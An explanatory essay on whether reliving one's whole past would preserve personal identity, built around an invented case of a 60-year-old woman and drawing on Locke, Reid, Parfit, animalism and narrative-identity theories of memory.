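# Full recall of a life: personal identity, memory enhancement and consent

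## What full recall means and which kind of identity is in question

Full recall is an imagined event in which a person re-experiences all or nearly all of their past within a short time. No known procedure produces it. The idea combines two long-studied subjects, how people remember and what makes someone the same person from one decade to the next. An invented case helps distinguish them.

Gillian is 60. She grew up above her parents' hardware shop in a harbour town, worked for thirty years as a land surveyor, married, divorced and raised a daughter. Her brother Keith died when she was 24. At 19 she turned down a place at a music college, and she has always said this was because her father was ill and needed her at home. Someone now offers her the chance to relive all of it in one afternoon, including Keith's last visit and the week she wrote to the college. Would she be the same person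 afterwards, and should she want this at all?

### Four things that people call total recall

"Total recall" can mean at least four different things, and Gillian could have any one of them without the rest.

The full recall on offer is an event that lasts one afternoon. The definition doesn't specify how much of it she will remember afterward. A week later, she might remember that afternoon as patchily as any other.

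Total access is a lasting ability to retrieve any past episode at will. Gillian might use it twice a year to settle an argument with her daughter, and never use it to recall her divorce. Total access is the clearest case of memory enhancement, meaning an improvement in the ability to store or retrieve memories. An afternoon of full recall fits that term less well, since it could leave her memory working as it did before.

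Total recording stores a complete record of her experience outside her brain. She could own this archive and remember no more than she does today. Playing back only her waking hours at normal speed would take about forty years, so in practice she would have to search it, and other people could search it too.

Selective recall means retrieving only some episodes, chosen either by the person or by a system. Gillian might ask for every hour she spent with Keith and nothing else. If a system chose, she might not know what it had left out.

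Evidence and objections that apply to one of these often do not apply to the others. Findings about people who wear cameras are relevant to total recording but may have little to do with an afternoon of reliving. The fear that sixty years at once would overwhelm her is an objection to full recall, but hardly to an ability she can choose not to use.

### How remembering works

Gillian would relive her episodic memories. Andonovski and Michaelian (2025), in *Memory*, describe episodic memory as the system that lets people recollect events they personally experienced, with a distinctive sense of reliving them. Factual memory, which psychologists call semantic memory, holds general knowledge about the world and a good deal about oneself. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, give the example of knowing one's own place and year of birth, which nobody knows by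 re-experiencing the birth. Remembering last night's chicken supper, by contrast, is episodic.

A memory of an event in one's own life can be merely factual. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), an adult remembers that he visited the CN Tower in Toronto as a child, but only because his parents later told him. Gillian has many memories like this, such as knowing that she had measles at three because her mother used to talk about it. Autobiographical memory is everything a person remembers about their own life, including both factual memories and memories of episodes. Full recall is meant to include the episodes, so a perfectly accurate list of what she did on every day since 1966 would not be full recall.

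Psychologists usually divide memory into encoding, storage and retrieval, though in practice these stages overlap. Encoding turns an experience into a form that the brain can store. Andonovski and Michaelian note that people typically remember something better when they process its meaning than when they process only its look or sound. Storage maintains the information over time and includes consolidation, which strengthens memory traces and makes them last. Retrieval gets the information back, often with the help of a cue such as a smell.

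Suppose that Gillian cannot remember her seventh birthday. She may never have encoded much of it, the information may have decayed or been interfered with by later birthdays, or it may still be there but no cue reaches it. Better retrieval alone would let her remember the day only in the last case. In the others, the procedure would need to take the missing material from somewhere else, such as a photograph or a plausible guess, and it is doubtful whether the result should count as recall.

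Ordinary remembering mostly reconstructs an episode, although the word "recall" suggests playing a tape. According to the model in *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory*, a cue selects a memory trace, the trace brings back the gist of the episode, and the brain then constructs a scenario around that gist. General knowledge can supply details the person never attended to.

Zoellner, Heinen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toaster in the Bathroom*, tested this with household objects. Sixty young men spent about eight minutes in a virtual apartment with a kitchen, a bathroom and a bedroom, doing chores that involved 12 of its 24 objects. Half of the objects were where one would expect them and half were out of place. The toaster, for example, might be in the bathroom. The next day the men dragged each object to its remembered place on a floor plan. Of the 12 out-of-place objects,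 they put about six on average in the correct room, about four in the room where such an object normally belongs, and fewer than two elsewhere. The bias toward the normal room appeared for objects the men had merely passed. When they misplaced an object they had used, they put it in its normal room no more often than in an unrelated one.

Some of those four placements may have been guesses by men who knew they had forgotten, so the result does not establish that anyone vividly remembered a toaster in the kitchen. It does indicate where people tend to get missing details. The delay was one day, whereas Gillian's would be decades.

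Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, reports a virtual consensus among researchers that episodic memory is highly reconstructive and rarely reproduces an experience exactly. Details can change when a memory is encoded, consolidated, retrieved, and stored again after retrieval. The changes are usually systematic. For example, if a colleague nearly always comes to meetings, someone may remember her being at one she missed. Many researchers regard this as useful, because people seldom need to know exactly what happened on one occasion and often need to know how such occasions tend to go. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett took this view as early as 1932, and Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, quotes his remark that "literal recall is extraordinarily unimportant". Schechtman allows for exceptions, such as testimony in court.

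How much of a memory is rebuilt is less settled. Some philosophers hold that a genuine memory can contain nothing that was not in the original experience. Michaelian, by contrast, has argued that a genuine memory need not contain anything retained from the event, provided that a reliable system for constructing past episodes produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that more moderate versions of these views may be compatible, with storage supplying the materials and remembering putting them together.

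All this makes the offer to Gillian ambiguous. It could mean an exact reproduction of her past experience, which her memory has seldom if ever given her, or it could mean that she remembers in the ordinary way, only far more and far faster. In the second case, she would get sixty years of largely plausible episodes that each felt like reliving the past, but an unknown share of the details would be wrong, such as a toaster in the wrong room. The difference could matter a great deal when she recalls the week of the letter to the college.

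### Three questions about being the same

"Would she be the same person?" runs together at least three questions.

One kind of identity is numerical identity, which means being one and the same individual at two times. For example, is the woman we meet before lunch the same individual as the woman we meet at supper, or are there two women? Philosophers disagree about whether the answer depends on psychological links, the living body, some combination of these, or nothing we can state informatively.

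When people call someone "a different person" in everyday speech, they rarely mean that she is numerically a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that saying someone has become a different person presupposes that she existed before and exists now, and that she has changed in some important way. If Gillian's daughter says this about her mother in the following weeks, she is complaining about such a change and taking her mother's numerical identity for granted.

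She means her mother's character and life story. Character covers lasting dispositions, such as Gillian's stubbornness. Narrative identity is a person's understanding of who they are, drawn from their life story, and Gillian's depends heavily on being the one who stayed at home. That understanding can shape how she lives even if it gets the facts wrong. Knowledge of one's character can also survive the loss of one's life story. Klein and Nichols describe a patient, D.B., who after a cardiac arrest could not recollect a single event from his life and was unaware that he had a past, yet still knew his own traits.

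Then there is the matter of how it feels to her. Davis, Tippett and Addis (2026), in *Towards a comprehensive understanding of the processes underlying phenomenological continuity*, use the term "phenomenological continuity" for the experience of oneself as extended in time, and they distinguish it from the continuity of a person's self-concept and life story. One might expect this feeling to rest on episodic memory. But studies that they cite found that people who had lost much of their episodic memory, through Alzheimer's disease or damage to the hippocampus, were as likely as healthy people to say that they were fundamentally the same person as before. (The hippocampus is a brain structure central to forming and retrieving such memories.)

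So something else must contribute. The review of 153 publications identifies several candidates, including signals from inside the body, the experience of living in the same body with the same habits, the processing of time, a stable course of life, and nostalgia. The evidence for these is uneven. For internal bodily signals, the search found only 13 papers, most of them theoretical, and no direct test of whether disturbing those signals disturbs the feeling of continuity. Still, if the feeling has several sources, giving Gillian more episodes need not strengthen it, and a sudden break in the life she thought she had led might even weaken it.

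The answer also depends a good deal on how one asks the question. After brain surgery, the patient H.M. could form no new episodic memories. Davis and colleagues mention him as an extreme case of a self stuck in the present. Klein and Nichols mention him as someone who kept a sense of identity, because he loved to tell stories about the guns he had owned as a boy and plainly took himself to be that boy. Both descriptions could be true of him.

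A person can apparently also remember an event without feeling that it belongs to their own past. R.B., an engineer who was hit by a car while cycling, could afterwards recall incidents from his life, including when and where they happened and that he was there, but he told Klein and Nichols that the memories lacked "ownership". This is one man's account of an unusual experience, and philosophers dispute how to interpret it. If the description is right, Gillian should know that this can happen.

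Suppose that, during her afternoon of recall, she accurately relives the week of the letter and finds that she turned the college down because she was afraid of failing, before anyone knew that her father was ill. The story she has told for forty years is wrong, and over the next few months she becomes less patient with people who rely on her. Her story about her life and some of her character have changed, yet she still feels entirely like herself, perhaps more than before.

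Or suppose the recovered episodes only fill in what she already believed. She can describe the shop, the college and Keith's last visit in detail, and she tells her life story as she always did, but none of it feels like hers, just as R.B.'s memories did not feel like his.

In a stranger version, the procedure destroys Gillian's body while she sleeps and builds an exact copy, including the afternoon's memories. The woman who wakes up feels the same as ever and tells the same story, and her daughter notices nothing. Theories of numerical identity differ on whether she is Gillian, and neither her conviction nor her daughter's can settle the question.

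Gillian's memories are evidence of who she is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes evidence that someone is the same individual from what being the same individual consists in. A court can identify a criminal by his fingerprints, even though he could lose his fingers and still be the same person. Memory might likewise only be evidence, or it might be part of what makes Gillian the woman who wrote that letter.

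### What each kind of evidence could contribute

We have to rely mostly on argument to answer questions of numerical identity. Measuring Gillian before and after would not settle whether she had survived, because people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about that. Laboratory research can help with two earlier questions, whether a brain keeps enough of a life for full recall to be possible and how quickly anyone could recall it all.

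People with exceptional memory, and people with almost none, are the closest thing to a natural experiment on life story and the feeling of being the same. They are few, and most have had their condition for years, whereas Gillian would acquire hers in an afternoon. People who report seeing their lives again when close to death describe something that seems more like full recall. But researchers collect these reports afterwards, so the people giving them are relying on memory and may be reconstructing what they experienced.

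Everyday recording devices provide evidence about outside archives and about what happens to the memory of people who rely on them. Surveys can show what people believe about memory and the self, and what they would want for themselves. If a large majority believed that Gillian survives her afternoon, that would not make it true, though it might give her some idea of how her family would treat her the next morning.

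## Arguments about whether she would be the same individual

### Locke's criterion and the forgotten flogging

Most attempts to tie a person's survival to memory go back to a chapter in John Locke's seventeenth-century *An essay concerning human understanding*. Locke described a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". On his account, such a being is the same person as far back as its consciousness extends. Gillian is therefore the person who wrote to the music college if she can now be conscious of writing that letter as something she did. Later philosophers usually take this consciousness to mean episodic memory and call this view the memory criterion, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some doubt about whether Locke held it.

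Locke distinguished the person from the "man", meaning the living human animal. He argued that if a prince's soul, with all its consciousness of the prince's life, entered a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be the prince, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler. He also accepted that someone who has irretrievably lost the memory of part of their life is the same man who lived it, but not the same person. So Gillian the human animal has lived for 60 years, but Gillian the person may not have lived all of them.

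Locke also came close to describing full recall, but he said that nobody ever has "the whole train of all our past actions" in sight at once. He knew that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. Full recall would bring back every memory at once, and on his view it would extend Gillian's responsibility as well as her knowledge. He treated "person" as a legal term, used for assigning actions and their merit, and he thought it reasonable to expect that on the Day of Judgment nobody would answer for what he knows nothing of. Suppose that Gillian took money from the shop till when she was twelve and has since completely forgotten doing so. On Locke's view, she is not now the person who took it, but reliving the theft would make her that person again.

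The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid found a contradiction in this, using a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* quotes in full. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer, who captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general, who remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. If remembering is enough to make someone the same person, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy. If remembering is also necessary, the general is not the boy, which contradicts the first conclusion.

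If the old general had full recall for an afternoon, the contradiction would disappear. He would remember the flogging himself, so the memory criterion would make him the same person as the boy directly, as well as through the officer. Reid's counterexample would not apply to anyone who remembered their whole life.

However, the repair lasts only as long as the memory. If the general forgets the flogging again a week later, Reid's objection applies again, with that week as the last stage of the story. Total access would serve the criterion better because it is a lasting ability. Neither solves the problem for the many generals who never receive the treatment.

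Repairing identity so late is also odd. Gillian remembers nothing before she was three, so on the memory criterion she seems to have begun at about three. If full recall reaches back to her birth, she began in 1966, and what happened one afternoon in her sixties has changed when she began. Hershenov (2007), in *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation*, argues that the criterion does lead to backward causation and that it threatens Locke's own principle that one thing cannot have two beginnings.

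A follower of Locke could answer that Gillian had been that infant all along, because Locke wrote of memories lost beyond any possibility of retrieval, and a memory that some procedure can retrieve is not lost in that sense. But then her identity with the infant depends on which memories count as possible to retrieve. These might be only the memories that a familiar smell could bring back, or all those that any technology might ever bring back, and Locke doesn't specify which.

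The usual repair to the criterion does not require the general to remember the boy's experiences. The general remembers the officer's experiences and the officer remembered the boy's, so an overlapping chain of memories joins the general to the boy. Jonathan Bennett, in notes to his edition of Reid's *Memory*, suggests that Locke may have taken this for granted as ordinary logic, and that Reid read him uncharitably. Such chains remove Reid's contradiction, but Hershenov argues that they do not remove the problem of backward causation.

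### Memories that might be someone else's

Another early objection would apply even to a person who remembered everything. In 1736 Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed*, wrote that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" that identity, just as knowing a truth cannot make it true. Remembering the letter tells Gillian that she wrote it, but she would have written it whether or not she remembered. Reid agreed, and held that personal identity is simple and that nobody can analyse it into anything else. On their view, the afternoon would give Gillian much more evidence of who she has been without making her any more the same person.

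Later philosophers drew on Butler to argue that defining personal identity by memory is circular. People can seem to remember things they never did, so the definition must count only genuine memories. But a memory is genuine only if the event happened to the person remembering it, and establishing that requires already knowing whether they are the same person.

Suppose the procedure gives Gillian her brother Keith's memory of his last visit to her, with his hand on the door and her face as she opens it. We want to say that this does not make her Keith, because he had the experience and she didn't, but that reason already assumes that they are two people. Locke, who saw this difficulty, could not rule out that a mind might seem to remember doing something that another had done, and he relied on the goodness of God to prevent this where reward and punishment were at stake.

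Shoemaker (1970), in *Persons and Their Pasts*, introduced the idea of quasi-memory, which philosophers can use to help define identity without circularity. Someone quasi-remembers an event if her present knowledge of it corresponds to an awareness of the event that somebody had at the time, and that awareness caused her knowledge in an appropriate way. Knowledge that she infers from diaries or photographs does not count. The earlier awareness need not have been hers, and remembering is the special case in which it was. Gillian would remember the visit from her own side and quasi-remember it from Keith's. However, as Roache (2006) explains in *A defence of quasi-memory*, a quasi-memory of doing something shows only that somebody did it.

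Shoemaker observes that today someone may misremember shouting a slogan, but if his memory of it is full and accurate, he cannot be mistaken about who was shouting. This is true only because, in our world, all quasi-remembering is remembering. If a procedure could give Gillian Keith's experiences, she would no longer have this assurance and would need other evidence to tell whose each episode was.

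Philosophers still dispute whether quasi-memory avoids the circle. Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, accepts that some memories do not presuppose identity, but argues that the ones identity theories rely on do. According to Bernecker (2011), in *Further thoughts on memory*, her reason is that a memory's content depends partly on the rest of the mind it belongs to, so some of it would be lost in a transplant. Keith's view of the visit included what it was like for him to see his sister, and it is hard to see how that could survive intact in her.

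Bernecker replies by citing the case of R.B., the injured engineer whose memories did not feel like his own. R.B. came to "own" them again one at a time, over perhaps eight months. If he could have the memories without the sense that they were his, then that sense is not part of what makes them memories. But Bernecker needs to show that the same memories could have belonged to another person, and R.B.'s case does not show this, because he was remembering his own life throughout. Bernecker says that such findings prove nothing by themselves.

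### Counting the links before and after

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counted more than memory as a direct psychological connection. Someone who remembers an earlier experience has such a connection, but so does someone who carries out an earlier intention or keeps a belief, a desire or a trait. Psychological connectedness consists of these connections, and there may be thousands of them or only one. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and no one else is also continuous with the earlier person.

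Parfit thought it implausible to define exactly how many links make a connection strong, but he proposed that half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person is enough. The measure applies to each day in turn. Parfit had far fewer links than that with himself twenty years earlier, but he was the same person because an unbroken chain of strongly connected days joined his earlier and later selves.

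Parfit gave no figures, so these are invented. In this example, nearly everybody has at least 1,000 direct links with themselves a day earlier, so Parfit's threshold of half that number is 500. On an ordinary day Gillian has 1,200, of which 300 are memories of the previous day's experiences and 900 are beliefs, intentions, desires and traits that have carried over. She has only 40 links with the child she was on her tenth birthday, of which 4 are memories of that day and 36 are beliefs, likings and traits that have lasted for fifty years.

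Suppose she has 600 memories of the birthday after full recall. Her links with the child rise from 40 to 636, which would count as strong connectedness if she and the child were a day apart. The new memories connect the woman of 60 to the child of 10, so they add no links between her and the woman who got up on the morning of the recall.

Suppose that what she relives overturns some of her beliefs, aims and character traits. She has 1,200 links with the day before, so she would have to lose more than 700 to fall below the 500 that Parfit's criterion requires. She still remembers the previous day, so all the losses would have to come from the other 900 links, which are her beliefs, intentions, desires and traits. She would have to lose nearly four fifths of these in one afternoon. Learning why she really turned down the college might break a few dozen. Even if it broke 300, she would have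 900 links left, well over 500, and would still be the same person by Parfit's criterion.

A loss of 720 would take her below the line:

| Gillian at 60, compared with | Direct links before the recall | Direct links after it |
|---|---|---|
| herself a day earlier | 1,200 | 480 |
| the child on her tenth birthday | 40 | at least 600 |

That evening she would have more in common with the ten-year-old than with the woman who accepted the offer. This does not necessarily mean that she has ceased to exist. Parfit says that half the links are enough and a single link is too few, but he gives no rule for the numbers in between. He thought that some questions of this kind are empty. If a club stops meeting and, years later, some of its members start one with the same name and rules, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, even though we know everything that happened. There might likewise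 be no answer to whether she is still Gillian with 480 links.

Because the measure is daily, the speed of change matters. If Gillian lost the same 720 links at eight a day over ninety days, and formed new ones at the same rate, she would always have at least 1,192 links to herself the day before. She would end up just as changed, but by Parfit's criterion she would clearly be the same person.

Counting all links equally also gives memory a strange advantage. Full recall covers the previous day too, and might leave her with 600 memories of it instead of the usual 300. She would then stay above the line of 500 links even if she lost all of the other 900, so she would count as the same person with none of her old convictions, plans or temperament. Parfit wrote that he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character, so he can hardly have thought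 all links equally important. If traits weigh more than memories, a smaller change would put her below the line, but there are no agreed weights.

How the change comes about also matters, at least on what Parfit calls the Narrow version of his criterion, which requires continuity to have its normal cause. A radical change of character breaks continuity if it is unwanted and comes from direct tampering with the brain, but not if it is a natural response to an experience such as bereavement. Gillian's case is hard to classify because a machine acts on her brain, but she might change because of what she finds out, much as she would have if she had come across her old diary. Such changes shouldn't count as breaks merely because a machine was involved, whereas a procedure that made her more timid as a side effect would be tampering.

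These thresholds concern identity, which Parfit did not think was what mattered most. He held that connectedness matters more than continuity, both in theory and in practice, and connectedness has no threshold. If Gillian keeps 900 of her 1,200 links, she is certainly the same person, but on his view she has lost a quarter of something that matters.

### If she is her body or her brain

On other accounts, her survival doesn't depend on this counting. Parfit describes a Physical Criterion, on which a person continues to exist as long as enough of her brain survives as the brain of a living person and nobody else has enough of it. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, and most of them think an organism continues to exist through some bodily process with no psychological part. Gillian has the same brain and the same living body after the procedure, so on both views she is the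 same individual, and would be even if the procedure had wiped her memory.

The main argument for animalism is that the organism in Gillian's chair has her brain and seems to be thinking. If Gillian is something else, which would go wherever her psychology went, then two thinkers are sitting there, and she has no obvious way to tell which one she is. It is simpler to say that she is the organism. The main argument against animalism uses the example of a brain transplant. If surgeons moved Gillian's brain into another head, most people would expect her to wake up there, but the animalist has to say that she stays behind with an empty skull. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animalists generally accept that this is a strong objection but think that other considerations outweigh it.

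The views disagree sharply if the procedure destroys Gillian's body and builds a copy. The physical views and Parfit's Narrow version imply that the copy is somebody else. Parfit preferred two wider versions, one accepting any reliable cause of continuity and the other any cause at all, and both imply that the copy is Gillian. If the procedure makes the copy but leaves the original unharmed, both women are psychologically continuous with the one who arrived that morning. They cannot both be her, since they are two. Many defenders of psychological continuity conclude that neither is, so copying Gillian would end her existence even though her body was unharmed. Animalists hold that the original is still Gillian.

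The theories disagree much less about the ordinary version of the offer, where she keeps her brain. The physical views and those of Butler and Reid all imply that she survives. Parfit's criterion does too, unless the afternoon destroys most of her links with the day before.

Eric Olson, a leading animalist, and David Shoemaker argue that being numerically the same individual is irrelevant to moral responsibility and to concern for oneself, which may depend on psychological continuity instead. If they are right, Gillian could be certain of surviving in this sense and still wonder how much reason she has to look forward to the life of the woman who gets up from the chair. Gurba (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

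### Whether replay from a record is remembering

The memory-based views all assume that what Gillian has afterward is memory. That is doubtful for much of her life, because her brain may have kept nothing for the procedure to retrieve. Suppose a total recording exists, and the machine uses it to give her the week of the letter so vividly that she seems to relive it.

Parfit describes a case much like this. A climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious, and later tells him what it was. Years afterward the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, and his impression is accurate, but people never remember their last few experiences before being knocked out. He has the impression only because his companion told him, so it isn't a memory.

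C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher built a general theory on this kind of consideration in "Remembering" (1966). According to Shoemaker, they held that a person remembers an event happening only if he or she observed or experienced it. Shoemaker says they also persuaded him that the past experience must be a cause of the present memory. On this causal theory, the experience leaves a trace in the person that later helps to produce the remembering. Gillian therefore remembers the week if the recording prompts a trace she still has, as a photograph might, but not if no trace is left and the machine supplies everything, however accurate and moving the result.

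Bernecker (2010), in *Précis of memory*, defends a version of this theory that distinguishes remembering from relearning. To count as remembering, the present representation must have an appropriate causal relation to the past one, and its content must be the same or sufficiently similar. One attraction is that this explains why we say she would not be representing the event now if she had not taken it in then. A camera on the wall fails that test because it would have recorded the letter on the desk whether or not Gillian looked at it, but a device that recorded her experience from her own brain would pass.

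Passing isn't sufficient, because Bernecker also requires a memory trace to play a part. The trace need not be the whole cause, but the rest of the cause must be insufficient without it. So if Gillian's brain has kept the gist of the week and the machine adds the colour of the envelope, she can remember writing the letter, though she has relearned the colour. If her brain has kept nothing, she relearns everything from the replay. The hard case is a device that takes over from her brain and stores the trace her experience left. Bernecker allows that some memories could in principle pass from one person to another, which suggests that a trace need not always stay in the brain where it formed.

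Kirk Michaelian's simulation theory treats remembering as a kind of imagining directed at the past, which requires a reliable system but no memory trace. Vanbeveren-Lee (2025), in *Identity-Less Personal Past*, explains that people distinguish remembering from mere imagining by monitoring where their thoughts come from, and that Michaelian's radical version also drops the requirement that the person experienced the event. If Gillian's own capacity for constructing past episodes reliably uses the recording as material, the theory gives no reason to deny that she remembers. The case is harder to judge if a machine wrote a finished scene into her brain, because it is unclear whether her own system would have produced anything.

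Vanbeveren-Lee sees this as a way to defend Locke's view. If remembering an event does not presuppose that it happened to the person remembering it, Butler's charge of circularity fails, and memory can help to constitute identity. But the same step weakens the reason for thinking that memory is relevant to identity. If Gillian could remember an event she never experienced, her remembering it is no longer a reason to think she was there.

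Whether replay counts as memory matters less on Parfit's wider versions of the psychological criterion. He compares artificial eyes that send the optic nerve the same signals as natural ones. Even if their owner does not really see, what he has is just as good as sight, both for knowing what is in front of him and for enjoying it. Reliable replay might likewise be just as good as memory for Gillian's purposes, even if we don't call it memory.

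Whether reliving a recording counts as remembering matters for Reid's general. If he has lost every trace of the flogging and relives it from a recording, then on causal theories of memory he has learned what happened to a boy at school, but he remembers no further back than before.

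## Arguments about what full recall would do to a life story

On most theories of numerical identity, Gillian survives an ordinary afternoon of full recall, but her narrative identity might be harder to preserve. Several writers have thought that full recall would damage it, because they believe a life story depends on how much of the life a person leaves out. One might instead expect more memories to make the story fuller.

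### A life in summary

Theories that count psychological links treat each memory as a separate item that joins one past moment to the present. In *The truth about memory*, Schechtman (1994) argued that autobiographical memory often provides no such link, because it condenses experiences into a coherent narrative. If someone asks Gillian about Sunday lunch above the shop, she will say that her father carved, Keith came late and the radio was on. She is describing hundreds of lunches, and those three things may never have happened on the same Sunday.

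When the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou asked undergraduates about their summer holidays, they often gave such summaries. According to *Memory and Personal Identity*, a set of lecture slides, they spent only 21% of the time on specific events and much of the rest on summaries, such as having gone to a lot of movies. They kept summarising even when he told them to report only specific events. *Retrieval processes, phenomenology, and importance for self-identity of unique vs. repeated events* (Markostamou, Tanguay and Kvavilashvili, 2026) gives the 21% as a share of the events recalled, not of the time.

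A diary kept by another psychologist, Marigold Linton, suggests how summaries form. Over six years she wrote down about 5,500 events from her life and tested herself on a sample every month. She often "forgot" an event in the sense that she could no longer tell it from similar ones. As a kind of event recurred, she knew more about that kind of event and less about any one occasion.

The slides quote Schechtman's complaint that continuity theorists think memory builds identity "brick by brick". On her account, having any memory system lets someone see herself as having a past, and having her own memories, processed in her own way, makes her the particular person she is. In the invented count of Gillian's links with her ten-year-old self, 600 new memories of a birthday made an enormous difference. For Schechtman, they would make little difference until Gillian did something with them, such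 as noticing that the child at the party already dreaded playing the piano for guests. A procedure that changed how Gillian condenses her experience could alter her more than one that added a million episodes without changing how she condenses them.

Some evidence suggests that people count repeated events as part of who they are. Markostamou and colleagues had 60 adults, with an average age of 25, recall 1,880 memories of one-off and repeated events in response to everyday nouns. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the repeated events as slightly more central to their identity and life story (2.50 against 2.22). The difference appeared for events from the past year but not for events from ages 10 to 15. Everyday nouns are also unlikely to bring up the big decisions that people build their life stories around. So the lunches may matter to Gillian's story at least as much as an ordinary single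 day, but we can't infer how they compare with the letter to the college.

A life story needs specific memories as well as summaries. Vanderveren, Bijttebier and Hermans (2017), in *The Importance of Memory Specificity and Memory Coherence for the Self*, review research on people with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, who have unusual difficulty recalling specific events. Such a person might answer "whenever I'm on vacation" when asked for one happy memory. The difficulty tends to remain after a depression lifts, and it helps predict the course of the illness. This is evidence against treating detail as merely a burden on the self. But the research concerns people with too few specific memories, so it gives little reason to think that someone with the usual number would benefit from having them all. Vanderveren and colleagues add that hardly anyone has directly studied how specific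 memories affect the development of identity.

### The argument from forgetting

If a life story is a condensation, perhaps a person who left nothing out could not have one. The argument goes as follows:

1. A person has a narrative identity only if she understands her life as a story.
2. A story requires selection, because some events have to matter more than others.
3. Selection requires omission.
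4. Full recall removes omission.
5. Therefore a person with full recall has no life story.

In *On the Uses and Disadvantages of History for Life* (1874), Friedrich Nietzsche imagined a man who could not forget. Such a man would see nothing but change, stop believing in his own existence and hardly dare to lift a finger. Nietzsche thought it possible to live almost without memory, as animals do, but impossible to live without forgetting.

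In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James wrote that if we remembered everything, we would usually be "as ill off as if we remembered nothing". He argued that recalling any period would take as long as the period itself, and that we would never get on with our thinking.

Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Funes the Memorious" (1942) raises the worry that full recall might interfere with forming general ideas. Ireneo Funes, a young Uruguayan, is thrown by a horse and wakes up paralysed and unable to forget anything. He can reconstruct a whole day from memory, but doing so takes another whole day. It bothers him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 should have the same name as the dog seen from the front at 3:15. He plans to reduce each day of his past to about seventy thousand memories and number them, then gives up because the task is endless and useless. The narrator suspects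 that Funes cannot really think, because thinking means forgetting differences.

James assumed that recalling events takes as long as living through them, but Gillian is offered the chance to relive sixty years in an afternoon. His objection fits total recording better, since playing back a record at normal speed would take her decades. If Nietzsche is right, she might get up from the chair unable to decide anything. If Borges's narrator is right, she would remember several hundred separate lunches but no longer be able to think of "Sunday lunch" in general.

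Funes is fictional, however, and Borges made him unable either to forget or to overlook differences. His thinking suffers mainly because he can't overlook differences, and nothing in the argument shows that this must follow from being unable to forget. Real cases are a better guide to whether the two go together. They include the Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky and people with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM), who can recall events from nearly every day since childhood.

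Funes also has a life story. He tells the narrator that he lived his first nineteen years as if in a dream, looking without seeing and forgetting almost everything, until the fall woke him. The story has a clear turning point, and in telling it he leaves out nearly everything he remembers.

### Selecting after everything has come back

Funes can do this because the third step of the argument conflates leaving something out of memory with leaving it out of a story. A historian with every document a town ever produced can still write a short history of it without destroying the rest. Strawson (2004), in *Against Narrativity*, makes the same point about journalists, who select among the facts without falsifying them, although he is otherwise critical of life stories.

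A life story may be selective without leaving anything out. Schechtman, interviewed in niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, says that narratives involve "selectivity of emphasis", and that events in a life differ in significance much as events in a narrative do. Her example is stopping at a coffee shop on the way to work, which becomes important only because one meets one's future partner there. Gillian could recall every morning of her life and still give most of the weight to a few of them.

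So even with total access, she would still retrieve very little of what she could, and she would select it much as she does now. An afternoon of full recall might soon fade like any other. The argument is strongest against a condition like Funes's, in which memories are permanent and can't be kept out, but nobody has offered her that. During the afternoon she might have no sense of her life as a story, since the week of the letter would get no more attention than any week of waiting for buses. But people lose track of their life stories for hours at a time when absorbed in a film, and we don't usually say that this harms their identity.

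A more modest version of the argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that Gillian would have to do the sorting that forgetting normally does without effort. In the model that Vanderveren and colleagues use, a person's current goals influence which experiences she is likely to store and later recall. If full recall left every episode equally vivid, Gillian would have to decide for herself which ones mattered. She has lived about 21,900 days, so spending one minute on each would take 365 hours, or about nine working weeks. She would also need a standard of importance, and the most obvious one is the story she already tells about her life. She might then pick the episodes that fit that story and end up with the same one, with more examples. That would be disappointing, but she would still have her story.

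Reliving may also lack hindsight, which a story needs more than it needs omission. In the niin & näin interview, Schechtman says that following a narrative means taking up several points of view at once, including those of the characters, the narrator and the reader. She thinks people do something similar with their own lives. When Keith left Gillian's flat for the last time, neither of them knew he wouldn't be back. If she relives the evening exactly as she experienced it, she might get only an ordinary visit from a brother who wanted to borrow a ladder, because recognising it as his last visit requires knowing what happened afterwards.

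Harrelson (2016) makes the related point in *Narrative Identity and Diachronic Self-Knowledge* that some descriptions of an event become available only in retrospect. A perfect replay of her experience would therefore leave out some of the most important truths about it. Whether this matters depends on whether the procedure suppresses what she now knows while she relives the visit. If it does, she can fit the visit into her life story only afterwards. If it doesn't, she may understand the visit better than she ever has.

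### Correcting a self-serving story

The case for full recall begins with a bias in what people ordinarily remember. Harrelson describes psychological work suggesting that people more readily recall episodes that fit their self-image. A woman who thinks of herself as independent, for example, more readily recalls the times she turned men down or earned her own money. These memories seem to support her self-image, but they are poor evidence for it because it influenced which episodes she recalled. Harrelson takes this as a reason to doubt the stories people tell about themselves.

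Gillian cannot check her own story just by thinking harder. If she sees herself as the daughter who stayed, she will tend to remember hospital visits and evenings behind the counter. Pride may also change what she remembers. Strawson quotes an aphorism of Nietzsche's about a person who remembers doing something, is too proud to accept having done it, and eventually gives up the memory. A procedure that brought back everything would at least return the episodes she has not wanted to look for.

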